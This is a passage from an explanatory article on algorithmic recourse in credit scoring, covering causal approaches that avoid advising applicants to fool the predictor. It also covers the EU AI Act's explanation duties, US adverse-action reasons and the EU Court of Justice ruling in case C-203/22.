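This is below the bank's threshold. Once the bank retrains its model, it will refuse everyone in the group, including the people who had three cards to begin with.

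Part of the solution is to consider how features affect each other. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) treats a recommendation as an action in the world instead of an edit to a data file. Someone who earns more will usually save more too, so they may need a smaller raise than a calculation that keeps savings fixed would suggest. This gives better advice on how to get approved, but the goal is still to change the model's decision.

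König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, criticise this approach, which Karimi and colleagues developed, because it can recommend actions that win approval without improving the applicant's real situation. They call this fooling the predictor. Their method recommends only actions that should improve the target itself, such as the chance of repaying. Paying off another debt could qualify, because it leaves more money for the new loan. The method also uses causal knowledge to design a decision system that remains accurate after people have acted on the recommendations, so that applicants who really improve can expect approval.

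*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, 2026) studies how applicants and a lender respond to each other. Recourse that ignores causes can encourage applicants to make large changes in behaviour that don't improve repayment, such as opening dummy credit card accounts. In experiments on real and partly simulated credit data, models that accounted for causal responses reduced this incentive.

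Both methods depend on knowing what causes repayment, which a bank can't learn from its model or from attribution scores. König and colleagues' guarantee holds only if that causal knowledge is correct. An applicant who cares only about approval might reasonably prefer advice on how to get the model to approve the loan. But a lender that gives such advice would be helping people take on loans they are no more likely to repay.

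### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Haufe and colleagues quote its requirement that developers design high-risk systems "to enable deployers to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a bank.

This is interpretation in the broader sense, since nobody can judge what use is appropriate from feature scores alone. The Act's rules on instructions support this reading, because they require developers to describe the system's intended purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its training data and its performance for particular groups. The people who oversee a system must also be able to guard against relying on it too much. The experiments by Bansal, Jabbour and their colleagues suggest that adding highlights or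 heatmaps would not be enough to prevent such overreliance.

Under Article 86 of the Act, someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on certain high-risk systems has the right to ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one. The "main elements" are closer to the narrow sense of interpretability, since a list of the most important features might cover part of them, but the system's role depends on what the bank's staff did with the output.

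The Act originally required these provisions to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the design requirements for uses such as credit scoring until December 2027 at the latest. A lender's duties under the Act in late 2026 therefore depend on whether that delay takes effect.

Some older laws are closer to the narrow sense. American lenders must give rejected applicants the specific principal reasons, such as card balances too high for the credit limits, and can't simply say the score was too low. A French law of 2016 entitles people to ask public bodies for the source of the data behind an algorithmic decision, the parameters used and, where appropriate, the weights applied to their own case.

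The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already requires companies to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated credit decisions. The EU Court of Justice ruled on this requirement on 27 February 2025 (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

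The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a question about the model, so it belongs to the narrow sense of interpretability, but attribution scores answer it unreliably, as the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues showed. A company can instead change the data and run the model again. The result would help a customer contest the decision, which is one of the purposes the court had in mind, but it wouldn't show whether making that change in real life would make the customer more likely to pay their bills.
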